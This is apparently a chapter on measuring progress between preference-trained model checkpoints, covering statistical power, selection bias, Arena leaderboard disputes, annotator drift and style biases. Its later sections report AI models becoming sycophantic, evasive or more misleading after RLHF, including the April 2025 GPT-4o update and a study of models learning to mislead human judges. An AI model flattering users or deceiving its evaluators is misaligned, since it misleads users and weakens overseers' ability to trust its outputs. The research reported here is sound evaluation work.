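The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80 percent. If p is the true win rate among decisive prompts, a two-sided test at the 5 percent level needs approximately

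$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the power. For 90 percent power, 1.28 replaces 0.84. The denominator matters most, because halving the distance from 50 percent roughly quadruples the number of prompts.

| True win rate | Decisive prompts, 80% power | Decisive prompts, 90% power | All prompts, 80% power, if 40% tie |
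|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,560 | 8,170 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 | 1,300 |
| 60% | 195 | 260 | 325 |
| 65% | 85 | 113 | 142 |

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of model judges in medicine, reports a required sample of about 114 observations to detect a rate of 65 percent with 90 percent power, which matches the table. These figures assume one independent judgment per prompt. With three judgments per prompt and a correlation of ρ = 0.3 between judgments on the same prompt, detecting a pooled win rate of 55 percent takes about 1,250 judgments on 416 prompts.

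The last column is the number of decisive prompts divided by the share of prompts that produce a winner. At the 44 percent tie rate between versions of the same model on Arena, a developer would need about 1,400 prompts to get 780 decisive ones. The win rates in the table exclude ties. If a 55 percent win rate instead counts each tie as half a win, and 40 percent of prompts tie, the later stage wins 35 percent of all prompts and loses 25 percent. That is about 58 percent of the decisive prompts, so about 470 prompts are enough. A developer who confuses the two definitions could collect nearly three times as many judgments as they need, or only about a third as many.

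Comparing both stages with a shared baseline also requires many judgments. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a planning calculation in which distinguishing 50 percent from 57 percent in two separate groups takes 796 observations per group. If an earlier stage won 50 percent of comparisons with the baseline and a later one won 57 percent, the developer would therefore need almost 1,600 judgments to tell them apart. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the later stage would win 57 percent of direct comparisons with the earlier one, which about 400 judgments could detect. Using the same prompts for both stages would reduce the number of judgments the baseline design needs, by an amount that depends on how similar the results are from prompt to prompt. The paper describes its calculation as approximate because it assumed independent observations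 and the data contained repeated measurements.

Human evaluations were already too small before chatbots. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) surveyed 117 rating-scale comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 language-processing conference. Of these, 69 percent used 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of annotators per item was three. They then simulated such experiments, using variation between items and annotators estimated from several large datasets. With the variation typical of most of those datasets, three annotators and 100 items gave adequate power only if the models differed by at least a fifth of the rating scale. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, also gives 100 as the median number of texts in a human evaluation. A pairwise comparison with 100 decisive prompts reaches 80 percent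 power only if one stage's true win rate is at least about 64 percent.

Low power also exaggerates the differences that pass the test. In an example from Card and colleagues, 65 percent of people prefer system B, and a sample of 25 detects this only about 30 percent of the time. With 25 people, the smallest significant majority is 18, or 72 percent, so every significant result in B's favour overstates its true lead.

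More recently, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) argues that prompts which bring out differences in quality produce larger margins and need fewer judgments, while open-ended prompts shrink the margins. A developer can save money by choosing prompts of the first kind, but the resulting win rate applies only to those prompts. If users mostly send open-ended requests, it may not show which model they would prefer.

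### The best of ten checkpoints

Developers often save many checkpoints and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose ten checkpoints are exactly as good as the baseline, and annotators judge each on a separate set of 200 decisive prompts. Each measured win rate will differ from 50 percent by chance, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. The highest of ten such results is on average about one and a half standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring checkpoint will have a measured win rate of about 55 percent. In roughly one in five such experiments, that result will be statistically significant if tested alone.

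The developer can remove this bias completely by evaluating the chosen checkpoint again, with new prompts and new judgments, and reporting only the new result, whatever it is. In this example, that result will be about 50 percent. The second evaluation adds 200 decisive prompts to the 2,000 already used. Running several new evaluations and reporting the best would bring the bias back.

Choosing the highest scorer is still sensible. If the checkpoints' true win rates also varied, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the highest scorer of ten would show a win rate of about 58 percent and have a true win rate of about 54 percent. It would be better than the average checkpoint, but only about half of its measured lead would be real.

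A comparison of two stages is fair only if both get the same number of attempts. If the DPO result comes from the best of ten checkpoints and the SFT result from the only one tested, selection alone could explain a five-point lead. Stopping early can also falsely suggest a difference. A developer who checks the result five times as the judgments come in, and stops at the first significant one, will find a difference between equal stages about 14 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

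### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes selection of this kind on Arena, a public leaderboard. It identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there in the three months before releasing Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period. Several of the paper's researchers worked for Cohere, whose models also compete on Arena. Arena published scores only for models that companies released, so a company could test many variants privately and release the highest scorer.

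The researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model to see what repeated testing could gain. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each plus or minus about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the identical copies' intervals overlapped, so the 17-point gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because picking the highest-scoring of many models turns that noise into an advantage. If 27 identical models had standard errors of about ten points, as these copies did, the top scorer would land about 20 points above its true level. A 20-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 53 percent.

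Arena's stronger objection concerns the size of the effect. The paper's simulation drew variants from a distribution around a score of 1200 and reported gains of 50 to 100 points from testing 10 to 20 variants, though the reported numbers are inconsistent. Arena pointed out that the result depends entirely on how much variation the researchers chose to put in. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena adds that the simulation mixed real differences between variants with sampling noise, and that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. Arena's own simulation included only the noise and produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation gives about 14 points for the same setup, and about 25 with 1,000 votes per test, the minimum for a listing.

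The two sides therefore disagree partly because they are measuring different things. A company that tests 27 variants will probably find one that Arena's voters really like more, and fresh votes will confirm it. But a rival that submits only one model doesn't have that opportunity, so the gap between their scores partly reflects how many variants each company tested. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected that Arena left this point out of its first response, and that unpublished scores hide how consistently a company produces good models.

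Arena said that any company may test several variants, as capacity allows. It also promised to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes, if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) extends the label to every model tested before release, until it has "enough" fresh votes. This is close to the remedy for ten checkpoints, except that the old votes might stay in the calculation. If they do, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce an 11-point bias only to about seven points. A score from the fresh votes alone would have no such bias.

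### Rankings that depend on a few votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues, in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change a leaderboard's top model. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the Bradley–Terry model to check that the order had changed. The method can miss smaller sets that would also change the order.

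As noted in the previous section, removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to swap Arena's top two models. On MT-bench, where mostly graduate students judged answers to 80 prepared questions, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74 percent. The researchers suggest that expert annotators and carefully designed questions made MT-bench more stable. But MT-bench also had only six models, so the comparison can't show how much of the stability came from better judgments and how much from a wider gap between the top models. The gap clearly matters, because when the researchers took the second-placed model out of the Arena data, they had to remove 38 votes to change the leader, and 63 when they took out the second- to fifth-placed models.

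The two votes were the ones whose removal hurt the leader most. When the researchers removed 1 percent of Arena's votes at random, about 575 of them, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. With 0.1 percent removed, it stayed first in 97 percent of trials. On the other datasets, removing a random 1 percent never changed the leader. This shows that Arena's top two models were almost tied in this dataset, so a claim that one was better is very weak. It doesn't show that the ranking as a whole was arbitrary.

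Arena's published ranks allow for some of this, since models with overlapping confidence intervals can share a place. Even so, removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place. Huang and colleagues stress that a confidence interval estimates how much the score would vary with a new random sample, while their check tests whether a small part of the existing sample decides the result.

A result can be statistically significant even if removing a small fraction of the votes would reverse it, especially in large samples. Suppose one stage wins 540 of 1,000 independent comparisons, and another wins 50,400 of 100,000. Both results have p-values of about 0.01. Reversing the first would require removing 81 wins, about 8 percent of the votes. Reversing the second would require removing 801, less than 1 percent. The second fraction is smaller because the lead is smaller, but the large sample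 measures that lead precisely, and it may still be real.

The check also identifies the votes responsible, so a developer can read them. The researchers had GPT-5.1 compare the responses in the two Arena votes, and it predicted that a typical user would have preferred the GPT-4 response to the far weaker model's. The Decoder quotes Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, as suggesting that the voters may have misclicked or not been paying attention. But deleting only those two votes would be a mistake, because the rival model may have benefited from similar slips. Any rule for excluding careless votes has to apply to every model, and the developer should write it before seeing which model it helps.

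## Comparing models across successive rounds of training

A later checkpoint can do better on both easy and hard prompts and still have the same overall win rate as an earlier one, if more of its prompts are hard. Suppose a developer compares its March checkpoint with a baseline on prompts that are half easy and half hard, and the checkpoint wins 70 percent of comparisons on the easy prompts and 50 percent on the hard ones. After more rounds of preference optimisation, the June checkpoint wins 75 percent on the easy prompts and 55 percent on the hard ones, but three-quarters of the June prompts are hard. Both checkpoints therefore win 60 percent overall.

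A confidence interval can't reveal this, because it covers only the sampling error within one round.

### What changes between rounds

Developers often change the prompts deliberately. Touvron and colleagues asked for harder ones as the Llama 2 project went on, and the average example in their preference data grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens over 14 weekly batches. If the prompts stay the same, however, developers can over-fit to them and test items can leak into training data, which is why LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) recommends updating a benchmark frequently. The win rate on old prompts may otherwise rise only because the model has learned those prompts.

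The annotators also change. The Llama 2 team kept adding new ones, while the existing ones became more familiar with the task. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) warn in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that their pool of crowd workers changed, and they expect its quality improved. Experienced workers may also have moved to more esoteric subjects, because the researchers discouraged repetition.

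Even the same workers can come to expect more of models over time. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that the scores of their early models were closer together than in a similar previous study of theirs. They think the main reason was a change in how they sampled the responses. But they also suggest that the workers' expectations may have changed, since by then they had mostly been talking to better, RLHF-trained models.

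New instructions to workers can change a result even when the models stay the same. In the 2022 study, flat refusals such as "I can't answer that" did well on harmlessness. When many of the same researchers ran a new evaluation later that year, they told workers to choose, between two equally harmless responses, the one that engaged with the request and explained its objections. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report a much smaller harmlessness gap than before between a model trained only to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless. They suspect that the new instruction raised the first model's score and lowered the second's. But they had also hired workers from a different company and retrained both models from improved pretrained ones, so they couldn't isolate the instruction's effect.

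Under the new instruction, the helpful-and-harmless model's harmlessness score fell late in its training. But a separate measure, which predicted how successful people would feel at getting the model to say something harmful, showed it becoming less harmful. The researchers suspect that the model was growing more evasive, which the workers had been told to mark down. A developer who saw only the first score might have concluded that training had made the model more dangerous.

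The opponent can also change while keeping the same name. A different system prompt can be enough to change it, as it was for ChatGPT in the Llama 2 evaluation. A company that hosts a baseline model may also update or withdraw it, so the developer should save the model's responses. On a public leaderboard, the set of opponents changes as new models arrive and Arena retires old ones from its battles.

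### When the baseline becomes too weak

A fixed baseline becomes less useful as the models improve. Suppose each round produces a checkpoint that beats the previous one in 60 percent of direct comparisons, and the baseline is as good as the checkpoint from before the first round. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the successive win rates against the baseline will be 60, 69, 77, 84, 88, 92, 94 and 96 percent. The first round raises the win rate by ten points and the eighth by less than two, although both rounds improved the model equally.

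Detecting the eighth improvement with 80 percent power by comparing each checkpoint with the baseline would take about 4,400 independent judgments, half for each checkpoint. Comparing the two checkpoints directly would take about 195. Careless annotators further lower the highest win rate a checkpoint can reach. If one judgment in ten is random, even a checkpoint whose responses are always better can't score above 95 percent on average. The developer should introduce a stronger baseline well before win rates approach this limit, and use both baselines for at least one round so that the old and new series overlap.

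Direct comparisons are also harder for annotators when both models are good. In the Llama 2 preference data, the share of pairs that annotators rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply over the 14 batches. A round with more near-ties needs more judgments, and its win rate depends more on how the developer counts those near-ties.

### Judging old and new checkpoints together

The best way to find out whether a June checkpoint beats a March one is to have the June annotators compare them directly, in one blind batch with the same prompts for both. Any change in the prompts, annotators or instructions since March then applies to both checkpoints. The result shows which checkpoint people prefer under the June conditions. The March annotators might have chosen differently, but this usually matters less because the developer is choosing a model for current users.

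To make this possible, the developer has to keep the old checkpoint working, along with its system prompt and sampling settings. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026), which trains small models to play dialogue games, reran four checkpoints from its pipeline on one machine with the same versions of the test software and data. The base model scored 13.05, the same as the organisers of the official evaluation had reported, which suggests that the new setup matched theirs. These scores were automatic, but the same check works with human raters. If repeating an old comparison under supposedly identical conditions gives a very different result, something has changed.

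Here is how a developer might divide 1,200 judgments in June:

| Comparison | Judgments | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| June checkpoint against March checkpoint, on the March prompts | 400 | Progress on familiar prompts |
| June checkpoint against March checkpoint, on new prompts | 400 | Progress on unfamiliar prompts |
| June checkpoint against the original SFT checkpoint, on new prompts | 200 | Total change since SFT |
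| Pairs from the March evaluation, shown again unchanged | 200 | Change in the annotators' judgments |

Annotators see all of these in one random order.

Comparing the first two rows helps detect over-fitting. If the June checkpoint wins 65 percent on the March prompts but only 52 percent on the new ones, the developer has probably been tuning the model to the old set. The gap could also arise because the new prompts happen to be ones on which the checkpoints differ less, so both sets should come from the same source. With 400 independent judgments in each row, a gap of up to about seven points could be due to chance. Replacing some of the fixed prompts every round keeps the set from going stale, and the remaining prompts still allow each round to be compared with the next.

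In the last row, the responses are the same as in March, so any consistent change must come from the annotators or their instructions. Some judgments will change anyway, because annotators don't always agree with themselves, but those changes should favour each model equally often. Suppose each of the 200 pairs gets one judgment in each round, and 40 judgments change, 30 towards the newer model in the pair and 10 away from it. A fair coin would produce a split that uneven only about 0.2 percent of the time, so the annotators' standards have probably shifted in favour of the newer model.

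The developer can then look for the cause of the change. If the annotators who also worked in March make the same choices as before, the change came from the new recruits. If the instructions are different, half of the annotators can judge the old pairs under the March instructions and half under the June ones. *Constitutional AI* could have separated the effect of its new instruction from that of its new workers by doing this with pairs from the same team's earlier study.

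### Using an anchor model

A developer tracking many rounds of training can't keep comparing every checkpoint with every other. Evaluating the same anchor model again in every round can put the results on one scale.

Suppose that in March, the anchor wins 50 percent of comparisons with the baseline and the March checkpoint wins 60 percent. In June, the anchor wins 40 percent and the June checkpoint wins 60 percent. Neither the anchor nor the baseline has changed, so the anchor's drop reflects the new conditions. In March, the checkpoint's odds of beating the baseline were 1.5 to 1 and the anchor's were 1 to 1, a ratio of 1.5. In June, the checkpoint's odds were 1.5 to 1 and the anchor's were 0.67 to 1, a ratio of 2.25. Dividing 2.25 by 1.5 gives odds of 1.5 to 1 that the June checkpoint beats the March checkpoint, or a win rate of 60 percent.

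This correction makes the estimate less precise because it combines the sampling error of four win rates. With 400 independent judgments for each, 1,600 in all, the 95 percent interval is about 50 to 69 percent. A direct comparison of the two checkpoints with 400 judgments would give an interval of 55 to 65 percent. Anchors are therefore mainly useful for following a long series of checkpoints, or when the old checkpoint no longer runs and the developer has only its past results.

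The correction also assumes that the new conditions affect the anchor and the new checkpoint in the same way. An instruction to penalise evasive replies would hurt an anchor that often refuses and help one that rarely does. The developer can check this assumption by using two anchors that behave differently. If one beat the other 70 percent of the time in March and 55 percent in June, the conditions have changed what annotators value, and no single adjustment can put the two rounds on the same scale. The developer should then return to a direct comparison.

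### How errors add up across rounds

If developers compare each checkpoint only with the previous one, they have to multiply the odds from every round to estimate the total improvement. Suppose eight rounds of training don't improve the model, and annotators make 400 independent judgments in each round. Sampling error alone could then put the estimated win rate of the last checkpoint over the first anywhere from 37 to 63 percent. Comparing those two checkpoints directly would narrow the range to between 45 and 55 percent, with 400 judgments instead of 3,200.

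A small bias is worse, because it pushes the estimate in the same direction every round. Suppose the developer always shows the new checkpoint's response second, and this position alone gives it a win rate of 52.6 percent, as it might have in the HelpSteer2-Preference data. After eight rounds, the latest checkpoint's estimated win rate over the first will be about 70 percent, even if all the checkpoints are equally good. Comparing those two checkpoints directly, with the same bias, would give an estimate of 52.6 percent.

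Picking the best-scoring checkpoint in every round also inflates the score gap between each model and the next. Bai and colleagues expected that, even without this selection, adding up these gaps would overstate the gap between the first model and the last.

A chain can also miss a slow decline. If a model loses two points on poetry in every round, no single comparison of ordinary size will detect it, but after eight rounds users may notice. Comparing the newest checkpoint with the first one, separately for each type of prompt, makes such losses easier to find.

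### Llama 2's five versions

Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2 in 2023. In each round, the researchers trained several candidates and chose among them using scores from their latest reward models, which was quick and cheap. They then had people evaluate the major versions.

Touvron and colleagues acknowledged the risk of choosing candidates with the same kind of reward model that guides the training. To check for it, they had three annotators rate responses on a seven-point scale. Higher reward scores generally went with higher ratings. They also scored the models with a second reward model, trained on various public datasets, and saw no sign that the two reward models were diverging.

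But a reward model can track quality overall and still be poor at separating similar responses. The team's helpfulness model scored the response people preferred higher in 81 percent of comparisons where they had rated it "significantly better", but in only 55 percent where they had rated it "negligibly better" or were unsure. Candidates from the same round will often differ only slightly. Averaging over many prompts helps, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias in the reward model.

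The published chart of Llama 2's progress across versions relies on model judges. According to the team's own reward models, Llama 2 overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third version. Because these reward models might favour Llama 2, the researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge, with the order of the responses shuffled. GPT-4 gave Llama 2 a smaller lead, though the latest version still had a win rate above 60 percent. In the main human evaluation, the largest Llama 2 model won 36 percent of its comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5 percent, so it won about 53 percent of those that weren't ties. The human evaluation used different prompts, so the change of judge may not explain the whole difference. Still, Llama 2 scored better when the judge was closer to its training process.

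As a last check for regressions, the researchers used comparisons between the new and previous versions from the next round of preference data. This test required no extra data collection and used new prompts, but it could still miss a decline in a narrow skill. By reading responses, the researchers found that the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. They fixed this by adding the best responses from all the earlier versions to the training data.

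### Elo scores for many snapshots

Bai and colleagues retrained their models roughly once a week for about five weeks, using new preference data each time. To see whether the models were improving, they had crowd workers talk to two of them at once. At every turn, each model wrote a reply, the worker picked one, and the conversation continued from there. Each choice counted as a win for the chosen model, except that they discarded choices the worker was unsure about. They fitted Elo scores to all the results together, measuring progress from the model at the start of RLHF.

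The researchers kept snapshots from several rounds in use at once, partly to make the training data more varied, which also let workers compare old and new snapshots under the same conditions. Scoring the models jointly from overlapping comparisons is safer than relying on a chain of comparisons from one round to the next, because one unusual result has less influence when other comparisons connect the same models.

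The reward model predicted a much larger improvement than the workers reported, but a large part of this gap came from a difference in the prompts. During training, a snapshot wrote only the final reply to an existing conversation, whereas in the human tests the two competing models had also written all the earlier replies. When the researchers had the reward model score the workers' actual conversations, much of the gap disappeared.

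Workers clearly preferred the models that used data from the later rounds, but those models also had about 20 percent more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore trained two more models with identical settings and equal amounts of data, one using only early data and the other an even mixture of early and later data. Workers again preferred the model trained on the mixture, which is good evidence that the later rounds of collection helped.

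For *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues used the same method to place 24 snapshots on common scales, with 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons average only about 37 for each of the 276 possible pairs. Fitting all the scores jointly makes so few comparisons per pair usable, provided the Bradley–Terry assumptions roughly hold. Scores from the two studies are not comparable because each study measured from a different starting model.

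*Safe RLHF* (2023) compared models from three rounds of training with each other and fitted Elo scores, once from GPT-4's judgments and once from people's. Both sets of scores rose significantly for helpfulness and harmlessness. It also reported that the share of harmful responses on its test set fell from 53 percent for the original SFT model to 2.45 percent after the third round. An absolute measure like this remains informative when every new checkpoint beats the old baseline, but it depends on a stable definition of "harmful".

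### Automatic judges between human rounds

Developers often use an automatic judge to choose which checkpoints people see, as the Llama 2 project did. If the judge rejects a checkpoint that people would have preferred, the human evaluation can't correct the mistake. A developer can measure this risk by also sending annotators a randomly chosen checkpoint that the judge rejected. If people often prefer it to the judge's choice, the judge is filtering out good checkpoints.

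An automatic judge can make results more consistent between rounds, but only if it stays the same. *ABot-ER* (2026) describes six rounds of post-training for a model that reasons about physical surroundings. In the early rounds, the developers were still correcting output formats and removing test material from the training data. In the middle rounds, they froze their evaluation rules and gave them a version number, so that later benchmark scores would be comparable. If the judge is a model, its exact version and prompt should also be recorded.

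*Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (Shinde, Besacier and colleagues, 2025) shows that a change of judge can make scores from different years misleading to compare. AutoMin is a recurring competition in writing minutes from meeting transcripts. Its organisers had no money for human evaluation, so they relied on GPT-4, which had also scored the 2023 entries. In 2023, a system called Zoom-long received 7.83 out of 10 for covering the main topics, equivalent to 4.1 on the five-point scale used in 2025. A newer GPT-4 system received 3.7 in 2025, so the published scores make Zoom-long look better. But when the 2025 judge rescored the old minutes, Zoom-long received only 2.4.

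The prompt had changed along with the judge and now asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the organisers also ran the newer GPT-4 with the old prompt. Across individual meetings, the 2023 scores still had a correlation of at most 0.63 with any of the new ones, so the prompt can't explain all of the difference. On the minutes that people had rated in 2023, the newer judge's official scores had correlations with the human ratings of only 0.17 for coverage and 0.13 for relevance, which were lower than the 2023 judge's.

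Simpler measures also changed. The organisers recalculated the 2023 entries' BARTScore, which uses a fixed language model to estimate how well a summary matches a reference. For minutes of European Parliament sessions, the new scores correlated at −0.69 with the old ones, so systems that had scored well in 2023 now tended to score badly. Even counts of shared words sometimes differed slightly, because the software handled special characters such as emojis differently. The organisers also found that 45 of the 91 sets of GPT-4 minutes they checked from 2023 had become attached to the wrong meeting. A developer who stores old responses for later comparisons should store each one with its prompt.

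When a judge has to change, the developer should have the old and new versions score the same responses before retiring the old one. Bai and colleagues faced a similar problem with reward models, whose scores have no fixed zero, so they shifted each model's scores to average zero on a shared set of several thousand examples. This aligns the scores' zero points but doesn't resolve cases where the two judges rank a pair of responses differently. People have to judge a sample of those pairs.

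### Arena's AutoEval

In July 2026, Arena began publishing automatic scores for new models that don't yet have enough human votes. The system, AutoEval, uses a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes. The new model answers real prompts from the site, each of which already has a response from an earlier battle. The reward model estimates the probability that people would prefer the new response to the earlier one. Arena treats these probabilities as votes, combines them with the human votes for other models, and calculates a score in the usual way. The process takes less than an hour. Arena labels the score "AutoEval" and updates the score once enough people have voted.

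Arena tested AutoEval by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scoring models released after that. The resulting ranking correlated with the ranking from human votes at more than 0.98. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90 percent of the time when their scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. This is impressive if it holds up, because a 15-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only about 52 percent. However, Arena reported the result itself, and the models in the test all appeared within about three months of the cut-off.

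It isn't clear how long such a reward model stays accurate. Arena calls human preferences "a moving target" and says that training has to combine its many old votes with recent ones that reflect changing tastes. Each retraining changes the reward model, so automatic scores from different months may not be comparable. A developer could also train a model to score well with a similar reward model, and AutoEval might then overrate it until people voted on it. Arena can detect such errors because people eventually vote on the same models. This is harder for a developer whose rejected checkpoints never reach an annotator.

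Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist promising models before a full human evaluation. With successive checkpoints, choosing from the shortlist may be the hard part, because Arena says human votes can't reliably separate models within five points of each other. A five-point gap corresponds to a win rate of about 50.7 percent, which would take nearly 38,000 decisive votes to detect in a direct comparison.

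## When annotators reward length, style and persuasion

Preference optimisation trains a model to produce the answers annotators choose, and annotators often reward qualities, such as length and style, that have little to do with how good an answer is. These habits therefore usually help the later checkpoint when a developer compares checkpoints from before and after preference optimisation, whereas they may help either model in a comparison of two unrelated ones.

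Even a weak preference for length can skew a comparison between checkpoints. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good responses 60 percent of the time. If each checkpoint writes the longer response on half the prompts, the win rate stays at 50 percent. If training leads the later checkpoint to write the longer response on 90 percent of prompts, its win rate rises to 58 percent with no improvement in content. Hiding the model names and shuffling the order of the responses can't prevent this, because annotators are reacting to the text.

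Lambert's *Beyond "Just Style"* shows how two checkpoints of Tülu 3 70B answer the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The SFT checkpoint wrote four plain paragraphs. The DPO checkpoint gave similar information with bold labels, numbered points and a bulleted list of applications. Its answer was more than 50% longer, even though the developers had used a version of DPO that corrects for length.

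### Length

In the summarisation experiments of 2020, length explained part of the feedback-trained model's advantage. More recent results show that its effect varies widely. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for testing model judges, people favoured longer responses most in Hindi, choosing them in 85.6 percent of relevance comparisons. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 percentage points more than the annotators did, and Qwen2.5-7B by 1.9 points less. When annotators declared a tie but a judge named a winner, the judge picked the longer response 68.7 percent of the time.

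The longer responses behind the Hindi figure may have been more relevant, so the figure doesn't prove that annotators were biased. More worryingly, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that clinical responses that won pairwise comparisons were systematically longer, and that preference was negatively associated with scores on safety-critical criteria. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest win rate could therefore pick a less safe one.

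*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that, in the data it examined, chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and length, sentiment and politeness each had limited influence on their own. But even a small bias in the training data can matter, because training may turn it into a consistent difference between checkpoints.

### Lists, headings and a cheerful tone

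LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) estimated how formatting affects Arena votes. With only formatting in the statistical model, lists had a coefficient of 0.111. If the features have a standard deviation of 1, a response with one standard deviation more lists than its rival would win about 53 percent of the time, other things being equal. Adding length to the model reduced the coefficient for lists to 0.031, or a win rate of less than 51 percent, because long responses tend to have more lists. Length itself had a coefficient of 0.249, or a win rate of about 56 percent.

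A feature with a small average effect can still matter a lot for one model. Adjusting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th place to 14th, but adjusting for formatting alone moved it to eighth. With both adjustments it came tenth, while GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth to 11th. These models are old, and the effect sizes may have changed since.

Arena later added emojis and tone to the analysis, using a Gemini model to label the tone of each conversation. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent. Neutral responses also lost to very negative ones, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them. Correcting for tone and style moved Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick down the rankings and Claude 3.7 up. In a statement that Willison quotes, LMArena described the experimental Maverick as "a customized model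 to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer.

Both analyses are observational. Cheerful or well-formatted responses may also have had better content, so the coefficients don't measure the effect of changing only the style.

### Confidence

An experiment can separate tone from content more cleanly. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave models hidden instructions to answer either assertively, as if they knew the subject well, or cautiously, as if they didn't. One group of crowd workers scored the responses for overall quality and another marked errors. Because the instructions might also change how many errors the models made, the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error.

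The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive responses. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer there, partly because cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. The instruction to be cautious also raised the refusal rate from 3.5 to 24 percent, so the researchers excluded refusals from this analysis.

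Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), which could mean that annotators reward confidence or that better answers sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality score. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness. The evidence is weak because the models differed in much more than RLHF. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, whose Command model was the least assertive for its quality. The finding about annotators is stronger and probably depends less on the age of the models.

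*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a newer study, compares a model before and after RLHF. It reports that the share of responses with a perfect rating rose to more than 80 percent, but misleading language also became more common. On a set of political questions, weasel words increased by about 9.8 percent, empty rhetoric by 6.1 percent, and paltering (misleading someone with true statements) by 4.1 percent. An evaluation that recorded only satisfaction would have shown a clear improvement and missed the increase in misleading language.

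### Agreement with the user

People also like responses that agree with them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research by Sharma and colleagues on an Anthropic preference dataset, in which annotators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model to score well on such preferences sometimes made it less truthful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions linking preference data to this kind of change in a model's behaviour.

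A developer can test for sycophancy without collecting human preferences. One way is to write two versions of each question, in which the user states opposite opinions, and count how often each checkpoint changes its answer to match. If the SFT checkpoint does this on 10 percent of questions and the DPO checkpoint on 25 percent, the DPO stage has made the model more sycophantic, whatever its win rate. The test should use only questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the user's opinion, which rules out requests such as a persuasive essay arguing the user's position.

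### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update because early users seemed to like it, even though some expert testers had doubts. OpenAI said its automatic tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good too. The expert testers had not been explicitly told to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI had also tested the changes in the update individually, and each had looked beneficial. It later concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is another reason to evaluate the finished checkpoint, even if every change has already passed its own test.

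OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and saw by Sunday the 27th that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one reply, not whether they will still be glad of the advice a month later.

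OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to expert testers' impressions. It also said that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a release even when user tests looked good. It planned better measures for its user tests and, for some updates, an optional trial phase in which users could give feedback before the release. Neither account gives figures from the user tests, so we can't tell how strongly users preferred the new model.

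The expert testers' impressions suggest that when several testers feel something is wrong but can't name it, the developer should turn their examples into a specific question for annotators to answer before the release. In this case, the question might have been whether the response endorsed something the user should reconsider.

### Did RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF made a model's answers harder for people to judge. It used two tasks with known answers. In the first, based on the QuALITY dataset, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Annotators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, based on the APPS dataset, the model wrote a program to solve a coding problem,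 and annotators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

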